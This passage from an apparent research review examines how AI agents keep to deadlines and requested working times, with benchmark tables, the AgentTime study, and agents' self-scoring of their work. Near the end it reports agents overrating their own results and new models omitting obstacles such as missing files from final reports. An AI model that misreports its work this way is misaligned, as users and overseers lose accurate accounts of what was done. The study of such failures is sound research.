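| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% on time, 33% right | 43% on time, 33% right | 75% on time, 74% right |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% on time, 30% right | 48% on time, 44% right | 34% on time, 34% right |
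| Qwen3-8B | 30% on time, 27% right | 36% on time, 20% right | 48% on time, 42% right |
| Qwen3-8B after time training | 53% on time, 33% right | 52% on time, 36% right | 56% on time, 52% right |

Time training increased how often Qwen3-8B finished on time more than it improved its accuracy. The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems, in which case the model would have finished 16 on time, up from 9, and got 10 right, up from 8. When given more time than it needed, the trained model also reasoned for longer, while the ordinary Qwen models barely changed the length of their reasoning.

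Much of the gain in punctuality came from the first stage, imitation, after which the model finished 47% of AIME problems on time. Rewarding only correct answers does not seem to teach a model when to stop. From there, ordinary reinforcement learning without time limits lowered the on-time share to 33%, whereas the time-based reward raised it to 53%. The gaps on the other two benchmarks were smaller but in the same direction.

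GPT-5.1 tended to answer in a single round of reasoning, and called the timer on 40% of AIME problems and 8% of the others. DeepSeek-V3.2 called it on every problem, and Ma and colleagues judge that it made better use of tool calls to track the remaining time. The tool only gave the time, so these results don't show that GPT-5.1 rushed or that DeepSeek checked its work. Models often answered late even when they checked the time. DeepSeek was late on two-thirds of the AIME problems, and Qwen3-8B called the timer on 94% of GPQA questions but finished only 36% on time.

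### Working for as long as the user asks

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set time rather than finish by a deadline. They collected 222 tasks, from multiple-choice questions to rebuilding software, and added an instruction to work for "a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent did each task three times, with requested times that were typically a factor of four apart, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The agents could check a clock and ran at maximum effort. In a separate test, the researchers asked them to forecast how long each task would take if no time was requested.

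| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Typical error in running time | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Increase in running time when the request grew 16-fold | 12.1-fold | 5.0-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Typical error in forecasts | 2.9-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.6-fold |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long the user asked it to work. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It followed the request much more closely on open-ended work, such as improving a program that could always be better. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran Fable and Astra in each other's software. The gap between them hardly changed, so it comes mainly from the models themselves.

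Astra was far better at keeping to a requested time than at predicting how long it would take. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median running time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. After finishing, the agents could estimate the elapsed time well from the record of their work. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues from that record, Sol's typical error grew from 1.07-fold to 5.4-fold, and the other two agents' errors rose to about 2.6-fold. These agents keep time by reading clocks and logs, which fits Garikaparthi's point that a language model has no access to its own speed.

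### What agents did with the extra time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko looked for checking in their agents' transcripts. In the 158 Astra runs that they could classify, after the agent had apparently finished, it rechecked earlier work in 74 and ran an explicit sleep command in 14. The negotiation study did not measure checking, and the tool calls in Ma and colleagues' reasoning tests only read a timer.

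Of these runs, 49 ended on time and involved more than answering a question. At the end, 24 of them were rechecking, 14 were sleeping and 11 were still working. A run counted as still working if its result changed in the last fifth of the time or a necessary job was running, so none of the rechecking runs changed its result that late. Long and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where most rechecks only confirmed what the model already had. Here, though, the agents may also have been rechecking to fill the time.

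These counts can't show whether agents check more when they have longer, because they combine short and long requests. The instruction to work for a full period also gives an agent a reason to recheck its work, which an ordinary deadline wouldn't. A direct experiment would give agents the same tasks with short and long deadlines, and count the tests they ran, the sources they opened and the results they recomputed before answering.

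Much of the extra time seems to have done little to improve scores. The longest time requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet Astra scored the same at both on 64% of tasks. It scored higher with the longest time on 23% and lower on the remaining 13% or so. Each agent did a task only once per requested time, so chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions. The benefit could still be large on individual tasks. Fable scored 36% on one computer-use task when the requested time was 15 minutes and 100% when it was an hour.

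Agents that worked longer didn't reliably judge their results more accurately either. In an earlier experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild programs and then score their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 worked for 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 for 17.5, but both overrated their work by an average of 20 points. Since these are different models that chose their own running times, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

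Two newer models differed more. GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually stopped after about half an hour, consistently overrated its work. Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. But Opus 5 scored 96.8%, so it had almost no room to overrate its work.

### Obstacles missing from the final report

A user who reads only an agent's final message depends on it to mention what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

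Leaving out an obstacle can make unfinished work look complete, just as stating a guess without support can make it look like knowledge. But the finding is about what the models reported, not how much they checked, and OpenAI did not show that time pressure caused the omissions. Added instructions helped, so the models could evidently report at least some of these obstacles without further training.
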